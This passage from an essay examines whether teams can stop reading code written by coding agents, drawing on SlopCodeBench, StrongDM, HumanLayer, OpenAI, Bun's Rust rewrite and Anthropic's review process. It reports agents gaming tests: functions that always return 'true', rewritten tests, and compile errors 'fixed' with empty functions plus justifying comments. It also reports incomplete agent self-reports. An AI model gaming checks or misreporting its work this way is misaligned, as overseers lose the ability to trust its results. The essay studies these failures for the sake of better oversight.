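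FrontierCode suggests that people can write down much of what a good reviewer looks for. But a maintainer has to spend time doing this for each problem, and a person or another model still has to read the code to judge a criterion such as "follows the project's conventions".

### Code that decays as it grows

The second copy of the mail code is an example of a wider habit among agents. Gabriel Orlanski, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested leading agents on programs that they had to keep extending. Orlanski's *agent copy pasta* describes how the agents copied and pasted existing code when they should have reorganised it.

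*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured what this does to a program over time. Its 36 problems are each split into three to eight steps. An agent writes a program for the first step, then extends its own code at each later step without knowing what will come next. In one problem, the program starts by searching Python files, and two later steps add other languages. An agent that built Python into every part of the program has to rewrite much of it.

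The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in a few overgrown functions, where a function is a named piece of code such as `redeem()`. They calculate it in two steps:

**weight of a function = number of paths through it × √(lines of code)**

**erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths ÷ weight of all functions**

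Suppose that, after several changes, `redeem()` has 12 paths and 64 lines, and three other functions have 2 paths and 16 lines each. `redeem()` has a weight of 12 × √64 = 96, and the others have a weight of 2 × √16 = 8 each, or 24 together. Erosion is 96 ÷ 120, or 80%. Anyone who changes the reset link will probably have to edit `redeem()`, the hardest function to understand.

Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the agent wrote out nearly the same code for each of seven options. For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. The table also includes two newer models from the benchmark's leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, as of November 2026.

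| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub projects, average | 19% | 34% |
| Agents in the original study, average | 44% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort listed | 16% | 56% |

The newer models' code is much less repetitive, and GPT-6 Astra's is less verbose than the GitHub average. But the models still put too much logic into a few functions. Program size may explain part of this gap with GitHub code, because one big function makes up a larger share of a small program.

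It is also unclear how much harm the decay does. Agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of steps at the start and 35.5% at the end, but this may be because the later steps were harder. Most of the code also failed at least one hidden test. Even the best run on the leaderboard passed every test, including those from earlier steps, at just 16.3% of steps. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how agents' code grows than of what is wrong with code that passes.

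Better instructions helped at the start, but in most cases the code still got worse from step to step. Telling GPT-5.5 to write a plan before coding cut its average erosion from 49% to 29%, and giving it a list of bad habits to avoid cut it to 21%. With either instruction, though, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests less often. Nobody reviewed the plans, and a programmer who knew what was coming next might have improved them.

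Horthy (2026) argues in *Why Software Factories Fail* that the cause lies in how companies train the models. He points out that training rewards a model when its code passes the tests, but the problems caused by a poor design may appear months later, when someone tries to change the code. He came to this view after his company had stopped reading its code for a while. The explanation is plausible, but he concedes that existing benchmarks can't prove his broader claim that models fail to maintain quality over time. According to AI Engineer, he has since run coding models on SlopCodeBench and published a comparison in October 2026.

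### Human readers miss a lot too

Defenders of upstream review can reply that reading the code wouldn't have caught many of these faults either. People wrote all 186 features in Zhao and colleagues' study, each with a security hole that got past whatever review the project had. The study can't show how often review catches such holes, because it included only those that got through.

Older studies, summarized in McConnell's *Code Complete*, found that informal code reviews typically catch 25% of faults, formal inspections 60% and unit tests 30%. Security vulnerabilities may be harder to find. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and on average they found between two and three.

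Reviewers are also inconsistent, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. The programmer Dan Luu reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that a workflow with heavy testing and no review gave him better software than any he has seen that relied on review. That is one expert's experience, and he put unusual effort into the tests.

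These figures don't show whether a team can drop code review, though they make it look weak. If a reviewer finds 25% of all faults, the review could add a great deal or nothing, depending on how many of those faults the tests also catch. The useful number would be the share of remaining faults that a reviewer catches after the code has passed its approved tests. METR's study comes closest to measuring this. The maintainers in it raised plenty of objections, but METR didn't check whether the objections were right or plant faults to see how many the maintainers missed.

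Readers and tests seem to be good at catching different defects. In the review comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted, tidiness came up far more often than security, so readers are most likely to catch the second copy of the mail code, which no test of behaviour can detect. They should also notice that the site now logs the user in, because the extra lines are in the diff. A reader who knows how large the table is can easily spot the slow lookup. Spotting the problems with two simultaneous requests and the guessable code takes more specialised knowledge, and a reader without it may well approve both.

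### What a spec can take over

A team that stops reading code can write some of these checks into the spec or plan instead.

| Class | A line to approve in advance | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Security | "The code in each link is random and too long to guess" | An attack that nobody thought of |
| Performance | "With five million links stored, the site answers within half a second" | The table grows larger, or another page is slow |
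| Timing | "A link never sets more than one password, even if two requests arrive together" | The test misses the brief interval when the fault appears |
| Structure | "Send email with the existing mail code" | The design doesn't suit the next change |
| Extra behaviour | "Don't log the user in or change the login page" | The agent adds something else |

The security and performance lines are the most useful, because a team can write them once as standing rules and reuse them for every feature. A programmer can turn them into tests, and the owner can understand them without reading code. Security and performance defects are also the ones human reviewers are worst at finding or need the most knowledge to find, so a team with good rules and tests for them could be safer than one that relies on a quick look at the diff.

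Structure is much harder to specify. The instruction "Use the existing mail code" prevents one duplicate, but to write it, the reviewer has to know that the mail code exists and guess that the agent will ignore it. An automatic tool can search for copied code without such an instruction, but it can't determine whether a design is good, because that depends on what the team will want next. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* makes this point about SlopCodeBench and concludes that nobody can write criteria for good design in advance. PostHog, which sells software for tracking how people use a product, suggests giving agents information about users and their complaints to help the agents anticipate the next change. That might improve the agents' guesses, but PostHog gives no measurements.

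The team can't list extra behaviour in advance either, because there is no limit to what an agent might add. Instead, a fresh agent should compare the code with the spec and list everything the new version does that the spec doesn't mention, and the team can then ask the owner about each item. The agent that wrote the code shouldn't make this list, because agents often leave things out of their reports, as Smyth and colleagues found. The owner might read "the site logs the user in after a reset" and realise that she doesn't want it.

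## What happened when teams stopped reading the code?

Several teams building real software have tried not reading the code their agents write, and have published accounts of it. None compared its results with those of a similar team that kept reading, and most of the writers sell something that depends on coding agents. The teams also differed widely in how much code they still read.

| Team | What people approved | Code that people still read | What the company sells |
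|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM | Specs and user scenarios | None, as a rule | Software that controls access to other systems |
| HumanLayer | Research and plans | None from July 2025, later all changes again | A workspace for planning and coding with agents |
| OpenAI | Tasks and acceptance criteria | Optional | The agent that wrote the code |
| Bun | A guide for translating the code | A lot, but far from all | The agent that wrote the code, through Bun's owner, Anthropic |

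### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the strictest version, used by StrongDM's AI team, in which people must not write or review code. McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues on 14 July 2025.

People approve specs and scenarios instead of reading the code. A scenario describes a user getting something done from start to finish, and the team often keeps it outside the codebase as a kind of hidden test. The team adopted scenarios because ordinary tests had failed. An agent would write a function that always returned "true", which passes a narrow test but is otherwise useless. Agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code.

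Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same scenario can go well in one run and badly in the next. A single pass or fail would mean little. A language model therefore judges each run, and the team calculates a score that it calls satisfaction:

**satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs**

Suppose the owner of the password-reset page has 20 scenarios and runs each one 50 times. In 19 scenarios, 49 of the 50 runs succeed. In the last one, a mail scanner opens the link before the user does, and only 4 runs succeed. The score is (19 × 49 + 4) ÷ 1,000, or 93.5%, even though almost every user with a mail scanner is locked out. A team that uses such a score should look at the worst scenario as well as the total. The score also leaves out any situation that nobody thought of, and it depends on a judge that may miss the same problems as the model that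 wrote the code.

StrongDM's software works with other companies' services, such as Slack, Jira and Okta, which manages logins. Thousands of test runs against the real services would exceed their usage limits, and some tests could do damage. The team therefore had agents build working copies of six services, which lets it run thousands of scenarios an hour. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation, then aimed to make the copy work with the client libraries that programs use to connect to the real service.

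That is a clever check, because outsiders wrote the libraries and tested them against the real service. But it covers only what the libraries do. Tests against a simulated Okta depend on many assumptions about the outside world, as did the proofs that Fonseca and colleagues examined. Occasional runs against the real service would catch some of the wrong assumptions.

Willison was one of a small group invited to visit the team in October 2025. He compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside team, which is expensive but works very well, and he found it remarkable that anyone would build security software this way. His main doubt is about money. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens. Willison, who gets by on a $200-a-month plan, puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

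McCarthy reports no satisfaction scores, no minimum score for a release and no count of the faults customers found. His account is good evidence that three people can build software this way, but weak evidence of how well the software works. Outsiders could learn more by reviewing cxdb, a program for storing agents' conversations that StrongDM has published, and counting the faults in its about 32,000 lines of code.

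### Who answers for code that nobody read?

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises an objection to StrongDM's method that higher scores wouldn't answer. If an access system failed because of an error that no human ever saw, the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code and the company that sold the product could each blame the others.

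Disclosure is a problem too. If a customer asked how StrongDM made the software, the company could truthfully say that agents wrote it, other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and it scored above a threshold. The customer couldn't judge that answer, because no standard defines a good enough score. The contracts contain the same disclaimers that software companies have used for decades. A confident company could instead offer a warranty based on its scenarios and scores, but according to the essay nobody has done so, partly because insurers don't know how to price the risk.

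The part about liability seems weaker than the rest. Those disclaimers protected companies just as well when people read every line, so customers lose little legal protection when people stop. A company can also name a person who answers for each change, whether or not that person reads code. Horthy shows a *Financial Times* report on an Amazon outage involving its Kiro tool. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error", which puts the responsibility on the person using the agent.

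The owner who approved the reset spec can explain what she wanted and why. But if someone steals accounts through the reset page, neither she nor anyone else can explain how until they have read the code. A developer quoted earlier said that approving a change puts their name on it. Approving a spec does too, but the person who approved it may be unable to repair the software. According to the essay, when unread software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

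### HumanLayer goes back to reading

Horthy's company, HumanLayer, stopped reading code altogether in July 2025 and had this problem within months. He had argued for reviewing research and plans because he couldn't keep up with a colleague's code. Teams that stop reading code are supposed to put the time they save into testing, monitoring and careful releases.

Eventually HumanLayer had a fault that its agents couldn't fix. Horthy tried better prompts, more research and reproducing the problem. When those failed, a person had to search through code that nobody had read for about three months, while the site was down. Skipping review had saved time on ordinary days, but it slowed the repair during the outage.

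Horthy thinks agents start to struggle with a fast-changing codebase after three to six months, because a change in one place breaks something elsewhere. He gives no counts of faults or outages, so the claim rests on his experience. Teams that read every change can also have outages they don't understand, and the models of July 2025 were much weaker than today's. On the second point, Horthy replies that models have improved a lot at isolated tasks but hardly at all at keeping a codebase in order.

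He now wants people to read the code again, after more careful planning. The plans had become a burden because some of HumanLayer's ran to a thousand lines. Reading a thousand-line plan before a 2,000-line change adds half again to a reviewer's reading. If she reads only the plan, she still reads half as many lines as the change contains, and she doesn't know whether the agent followed the plan. A 200-line document about the main design decisions adds only a tenth to her reading, and it might save time if she no longer has to work out the design from the diff.

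Horthy's new procedure separates those decisions. For the reset link it might go like this:

1. **Product review.** The owner and her colleagues agree what users should see, including what happens when a mail scanner opens the link.
2. **Architecture.** Programmers agree where the site stores its links and how it passes them to the mail system.
3. **Program design.** They agree on the main functions, what each one receives and returns, and which calls which. A reviewer could catch the double-use bug here.
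4. **Order of work.** The agent builds one thin version that works from the database to the web page, and someone tests it before the agent adds expiry.

Horthy says people tend to skip the program design because they assume a model can manage the rest once the architecture is right. He also finds that models tend to plan in layers, with all the database work first and the web pages last, so nobody can try the feature until the end. By then, a wrong assumption may be in every layer.

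Small changes still go straight to the agent. For larger ones, Horthy estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review, because the reviewer only has to check decisions that everyone has already accepted. If a fifth of a finished change needs rework, the reviewer and the author have to argue about the design again, which is tiring even though most of the code is fine. These figures are estimates and illustrations, not measurements.

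HumanLayer sells a workspace for this kind of planning and review, so Horthy gains if people believe that unread code fails. But his story is easier to believe than a warning about somebody else's software, because he admits that his own company stopped reading its code and suffered for it.

### A million lines and a cleaning day

A team at OpenAI began with an empty project in late August 2025 and banned hand-written code. *Harness engineering* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo, describes the first five months. The team, which started with three people and later grew to seven, had the Codex agent write about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. The agent's work came in roughly 1,500 pull requests, averaging about 670 lines each. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product.

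People chose the tasks, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and judged the results. They could review a pull request but didn't have to, and over time agents took over almost all the reviewing. For complex work, the team kept the plan in the codebase with a log of progress and decisions.

Scripts checked that each change followed structural rules, such as which parts of the program may depend on which others and how long a file may be. Codex could also start a separate copy of the application for every change, click through its pages, reproduce a bug and confirm that the fix worked. It could read the application's measurements, so an engineer could ask for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds and expect Codex to test the startup time. Böckeler's complaint that OpenAI's post has nothing about verifying what the program does therefore seems slightly harsh. But Lopopolo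 gives no count of bugs, and the team itself estimated that the work took a tenth of the time hand-coding would have taken.

The main problem was code quality. Codex copied patterns already in the codebase, including bad ones, so the bad ones spread. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later replaced the Friday cleanups with written rules, such as reusing shared code instead of duplicating it, and with agents that regularly look for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

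A team can turn some judgements about structure into automatic checks. For example, a rule about shared code would catch the reset link's second copy of the mail code. But the engineers probably knew which rules to write because they had spent so many Fridays with the code, and a team that never looks at its code would have to guess which ones it needs.

The team's instructions to its agents also went out of date. The team first kept them in one large file, and agents soon couldn't tell which rules still applied. The team replaced the file with about 100 lines that point to other documents, and it has an agent look for documents that no longer match the code.

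OpenAI's team also accepts risks that other teams can't. It lets changes through with few blocking checks, because agents can correct mistakes quickly and waiting would slow the team down. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly. Handling the reset link this way would be irresponsible even for a fast team, because fixing the code doesn't return a stolen account. The product's users were OpenAI's own staff and some outside testers, who are likely to be more forgiving than paying customers.

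OpenAI sells Codex and benefits if the experiment looks successful, but Lopopolo admits that nobody on the team knows how the program's structure will hold up over several years. Böckeler concludes more modestly from the project that automatic controls should direct people's attention to where it matters most and need not eliminate it.

### Bun, where the specification already existed

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. It was written in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, and mistakes kept causing crashes or memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had agents translate the 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. The translation took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

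Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each common pattern of the Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a guide, and agents wrote a second document on how long the program must keep each piece of data in memory. He read both documents and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting the rest.

The guide described how the agents should translate, but the old program and its tests served as the specification. Those tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one platform, about 60,600 tests make almost 1.4 million checks. Two reviewer agents also examined each piece of work. They saw only the diff, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

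When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones and added long comments to justify it. Sumner, who was reading the agents' output, told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Within a few hours the agents stopped using such workarounds. At the end he confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted or skipped any.

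Every test passed on every platform before Sumner merged the code. The new Rust version also fixed old faults. When he built the same project 2,000 times in one process, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and a later build of the Rust version used 609 MB. Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, saw a similar difference in its own memory leak test. The old version exceeded 900 MB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed below about 120 MB for 4,096 rounds. Prisma's test is useful evidence because the company had reported problems with the old version and had to rely on the new one.

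The translation passed all those tests but still introduced faults. By July, Sumner knew of 19, and his team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checks an assumption also did some necessary work. The Rust compiler leaves such lines out of the released program, so the work was done only in the developers' own build.

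Another fault would have been easier for a human reader to notice. An agent had set a table's size to 64 instead of the original 2,048 and added a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. The smaller table cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached that limit. The tests passed because none of them used enough files.

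The 19 known faults work out to about one per 28,000 lines of the original code, which is impressive for 11 days' work. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and nobody knows how many faults they would have introduced. At Anthropic's public prices, the work cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per original line.

More faults appeared after the stable release, *Bun 1.4*, on 20 August. Sumner's notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), published 15 days later, list at least eight fixes for things that had worked before 1.4.0. One bug made Bun abandon some network requests too early, and another could cut off the end of a download. The notes don't identify the cause, and 1.4.0 also added many features, so some or all of the eight bugs may be unrelated to the translation.

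Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* gives a frustrated user's view from just before that release. Sumner had promised version 1.4 for 7 July and then postponed it several times. The project had more than 5,000 open pull requests, and in the previous month a bot had made about 15,800 commits while Sumner made 790. These figures suggest that agents were proposing changes far faster than the team could decide what to do with them. They don't show that the Rust code is bad, and the delay may have come from the new features.

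Other critics have interests too. Andrew Kelley, who has attacked the rewrite, created Zig. But Piirainen quotes him as saying that Bun's code was full of hacks before language models wrote any of it. If so, some faults in the Rust version may be older than the translation. Sumner confirms one such case, an error in the Zig code that the smaller table exposed.

Bun is also only partly a case of unread code. Sumner checked whether the reviewer agents were catching real differences and read a lot of the Rust beside the original Zig. He could do that efficiently because he had written the first version and the agents had kept its structure. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks anyone copying the method needs a motivated engineer who knows the codebase, an extremely good set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing the result.

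### Starting without the tests

Most teams don't have a test suite like Bun's, which has about one test for every nine lines of the original code. Aviator's team had to write its criteria first, and spent two days on a spec with 65 of them for a feature of about 6,000 lines, or about one criterion for every 92 lines. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one criterion may need several tests, but the gap is large.

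The team could also have read all 6,000 lines in the two days it spent on the spec. One person working 16 hours would have had to read 375 lines an hour, which is a realistic pace for careful reading, and several people could have read more slowly. The two days weren't all extra work, because the team would have had to make many of the decisions in the spec anyway. Still, the example gives little reason to think that writing a spec detailed enough to replace reading the code takes much less human time than the reading would.

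Jain concluded from the trial that the tools aren't ready, even though he had good reason to call it a success. He runs Aviator and argues that people should not review code.

### How much do these accounts show?

McCarthy says that agents used to pile up errors until a program collapsed, but that since late 2024 their work has tended to become more correct as they continue. Horthy disagrees and says that agents still make a codebase worse over time. Both teams stopped reading the code in July 2025, so they had access to much the same models.

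StrongDM's hidden scenarios and copied services may have caught faults that HumanLayer's checks missed. HumanLayer also had an existing product with users who noticed when it went down, while StrongDM's team was starting fresh. Or StrongDM may have had similar trouble and not mentioned it. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right, but OpenAI's cleaning days and the decay that Orlanski and colleagues measured in SlopCodeBench fit Horthy's view better.

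The accounts most strongly support leaving code unread when something outside the code already defines the right answer. Bun could be checked against its old version and its tests, and StrongDM's copies of Slack and Okta had to work with client libraries. A new feature such as the reset link has no comparable reference, so its owner has to decide what is right, and the tests are only as good as her decisions.

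These accounts also suggest that a short trial will look too favourable. HumanLayer's serious trouble came after about three months, and OpenAI's team doesn't expect to understand the effects on its program's structure for years. A team that stops reading the code for two weeks and sees no increase in faults has learned very little about its risk of later trouble or the effects on its program's structure.

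Selective publication probably also makes the method look better than it is. A company that tries it and goes back to code review has little reason to write about it, unless, like HumanLayer, it has something to sell to people with the same problem. Companies' actual practices may be more informative than their published accounts. The Claude Code team, for example, has as much reason as anyone to show that agents don't need supervision, but it still has people review some changes.

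Horthy cites a report by Faros AI, which collects data on software teams, covering 22,000 developers over two years. It links heavy use of AI to a 31% rise in pull requests that skip review, a 243% rise in incidents per pull request and a 58% rise in incidents per month. The last two figures are hard to reconcile. If they described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that output rose. Even if the figures were consistent, they wouldn't separate the effect of skipping review from the effect of writing more code with AI.

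A company with many changes could run a much better test by having people read a random half of the changes it considers safe enough to merge unread. It could then compare the two halves on later faults, outages and how long the changed code takes to modify. Random selection would avoid the bias in Meta's figures for automatically approved changes. The test would have to run for at least six months, or it would miss the trouble Horthy describes.

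## Can one person oversee more agent work this way?

Reviewing specifications, plans and tests lets one person oversee more changes only if it takes less time than reading the code. The time saved depends heavily on how often the reviewer still has to read the code.

### The time for one change

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to read a typical diff and 12 minutes to read a typical spec. She approves a spec for every change and still reads the code for 30% of them. Her average time per change is:

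**12 + 0.3 × 30 = 21 minutes**

In a six-hour day she can handle 360 ÷ 21, or about 17 changes. If she read every diff and no specs, she would handle 12. In general, upstream review saves time only if:

**time to review the spec < time to read the diff × share of changes whose code goes unread**

The right-hand side is 30 × 0.7 = 21 minutes, so a 12-minute spec saves her nine minutes per change. A 25-minute spec would add four minutes to each change. Even with a 12-minute spec, the saving disappears if she has to read the code for 60% of changes.

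The calculation assumes that all diffs take equally long to review, but the ones she still has to read are probably the hardest. If those 30% take an hour each and the average over all diffs is still 30 minutes, her time per change is 12 + 0.3 × 60 = 30 minutes, so she saves no time. However, a reviewer who knows the spec may get through the diff faster.

The calculation also leaves out the effort of switching between tasks. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), Osmani describes working on five or ten projects or features at once. He once typed a request for dark mode into the wrong project's session, and the agent started building it.

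### Twelve times as many changes

Changes to Anthropic's monorepo rose about twelvefold between May and September, though this compares an average with a peak. If a reviewer's workload rose from 12 changes a day to 144, she would have two and a half minutes for each in a six-hour review day. If she approved one spec per change, at 12 minutes each, and never read any code, she could handle only 30 changes a day. If she still read the code for 30% of changes, at 30 minutes each, that reading alone would limit her to 40 a day.

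A company can add reviewers, but probably not fast enough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company with a "2x" target for its developers. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The reviewers seem to have kept examining the code, and the queue slowed down.

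Some reviewers seem to have examined agents' code less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written pull requests fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

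Wu, Wermke and colleagues suspected this pattern in developers' approvals of agents' actions. It doesn't prove that the reviewers let more faults through. They may have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those. The pull requests stayed about the same size, but size is a poor measure of how many faults they contain. The study also concerns diffs, and people may behave differently with specs. Still, a team that plans on 144 approvals a day should expect some of them to become a formality.

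### One approval for many changes

A person can save much more time by approving something once and applying it to many changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RADAR, the automatic approval system that Houck praised, works this way.

Some of Meta's changes come from codemods, which are programs that make the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated command. If a codemod doesn't use a language model, people vet the codemod itself, and its diffs skip the individual AI review. Other changes come from runbooks, which are standing instructions to an agent for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. An agent can write different code each time, so RADAR checks each of these diffs. The runbook must also have had no production incidents and few reverts or rejections in the past 60 days. A proven runbook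 can merge up to 2,000 diffs a day.

If vetting a runbook took ten hours and it then produced 2,000 diffs, the human time would come to 18 seconds per diff. This works because the diffs are so alike that they all raise the same question of intent, as when each one removes unused code. If they were new features, each would raise at least one question of its own. A mistake in the instructions would also be repeated across the diffs, which is a good reason for Meta's daily limits.

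The owner of the password-reset page can apply her standing security rules to invitations and email confirmations too, but she still has to decide what happens to an old reset link when a user asks for another. Combining a month's features into one large spec wouldn't help much, because it would contain just as many decisions.

### Agents as first readers

Agents can also read the documents before a person does. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends having one Claude write a plan and another review it as a senior engineer would. A person may well read drafts faster if agents have already corrected them, as in Abdo and Brom's workflow. If this halved the reviewer's time per spec to six minutes, she could handle 24 changes a day instead of 17. Agent review can't raise that number much further, because only she can say whether the spec describes what she wants.

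After the agent has written the code, other agents can compare it with the approved documents. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends this and leaves people to judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. This division of work is sensible, but it depends on reliable reports from the agents, and the reports in Smyth and colleagues' experiment were often unreliable.

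A reviewing agent may also share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code if both run on the same model. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) searched five weeks of logs for changes that another company's model had reviewed after Claude had. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the other model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund counted twice. About a quarter of all the other models' findings were wrong, according to Claude, which checked them.

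These figures exaggerate the benefit of reviewing with a different model. One pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and paddo didn't test whether another review by Claude would have found as much. But running a second model takes one command, so a team can easily find out whether it helps with its own code.

### Sorting changes by risk

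The largest gains come from changes that no person looks at. This table continues the illustrative example, assuming it takes 12 minutes to review a spec and 30 to review a diff.

| What the reviewer does | Average time per change | Changes in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every diff | 30 min | 12 |
| Approves every spec and reads 30% of diffs | 21 min | 17 |
| Approves every spec and reads no diffs | 12 min | 30 |
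| Skips 70% of changes, approves only the spec for 25%, and reads both spec and diff for 5% | 5.1 min | 70 |
| Skips 90% of changes, approves only the spec for 6%, and reads both spec and diff for 4% | 2.4 min | 150 |

Only the last row covers a twelvefold rise, and it does so because nobody looks at nine out of ten changes. The result depends on correctly choosing which changes someone should look at.

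The best evidence that sorting can work comes from *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the hosting company Vercel. A language model rates the risk of each change from its diff. Vercel later reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. This comparison is fairer than Meta's because both groups were low-risk. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the model had rated high-risk and a person had approved.

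The model gave a high-risk rating to 93% of changes that could affect data integrity, 92% of security changes and 0.2% of styling changes. The other 8% of security changes got a lower rating, though some of those may have been harmless. The model has to quote lines from the diff to justify a high rating, and Vercel tells it to choose "low" if it finds no evidence of risk. It could therefore miss a danger created by something the agent left out, such as a login check on a new page, because there may be no suspicious line to quote.

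Meta calculates its risk score differently, by predicting which changes will cause production incidents. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% would go unflagged, so Meta adds other checks and excludes some code altogether, such as code subject to US financial reporting rules. Changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but this comparison is biased in RADAR's favour, as the comparison of reverts was.

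### How the Claude Code team merges a change

The Claude Code team combines many of these methods. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and does most of the reviewing, according to Osmani (2026) in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*. Wang describes the steps a typical change goes through as of October 2026.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and a style checker, and another agent reviews the diff in a fresh conversation |
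| Automatic checks | Tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge |
| AI review | Several agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and the findings that survive appear in order of severity |
| Security review | Claude makes a separate check for vulnerabilities; open findings from this or the AI review block the merge |
| Human approval | A classifier asks for no person, one or two |
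| Merge | The checks run again with the change added to the latest shared code |
| Release | Anthropic's employees use the change first, behind a switch called a feature flag; it then reaches the early version of the product and later the stable one |
| Recovery | The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble, then turn off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change |

According to *Bring Receipts* (Grebenyuk, 2026), the classifier doesn't require a person's approval when a change affects only documentation, wording or internal features, or adds something behind a flag. *Bring Receipts* also borrows the team's rule that "the change sets the tier, not the author," so a senior engineer's change to a risky part of the program needs as much approval as anyone else's. According to paddo, changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the checks always need a person's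 approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, so even a change with one human approval may have had no independent human reader. As recently as March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". It also reported that AI review had raised the share of the company's pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%, so many changes probably got little scrutiny before.

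Anthropic now sells a version of the process. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command, `/ship`, that opens a pull request, reviews it and works on failed checks and comments for up to a week. Each team sets its own conditions for merging. The command does not commit changes to files that set the agents' rules, so that a person has to make those changes deliberately.

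AI reviewers need supervision too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. The team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. It also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the score improves.

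This process is careful, but it offers little support for upstream review because the team hasn't replaced diffs with specs. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, the team has moved away from design documents towards prototypes and discussions in pull requests. The team saves time because machines do most of the reading and because it can quickly undo many mistakes.

### What reverts do not measure

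From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, a team that reverted 2% of 1,000 pull requests in June and 1.2% of 2,000 in September would have gone from 20 reverts to 24.

Splitting work into smaller pieces can also lower the share of pull requests that are reverted. If agents deliver a feature as four pull requests instead of one and the team reverts one of them, the revert rate is 25% instead of 100%, although the feature failed either way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* warns that rising volume dilutes revert rates in general. Better models may also explain some of the fall.

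Many faults never lead to a revert. The Claude Code team can turn off a flag or merge a correction, and neither removes the original change. Nobody reverts an undiscovered security hole, or duplicate mail code that works. A user who can't reset her password because a mail scanner has used up the link may just leave. Adams and colleagues add that some reverts are only precautions, so a revert doesn't always mean the code was bad.

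Wang also tracks incidents, which is wise because one stolen account matters more than dozens of reverted changes to buttons. But incidents appear late, and neither measure shows whether the program has become harder to change or whether anyone still understands it.

### When to read the code

A team can decide what to read by considering what a failure would cost, how easily it could undo the harm, and whether it can test for the behaviour it wants. A workable rule is:

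1. If a failure would do little harm, look at the result and leave the code unread.
2. If a failure could do serious harm, but the team can undo that harm quickly and test all the behaviour that matters, approve the tests and leave the code unread.
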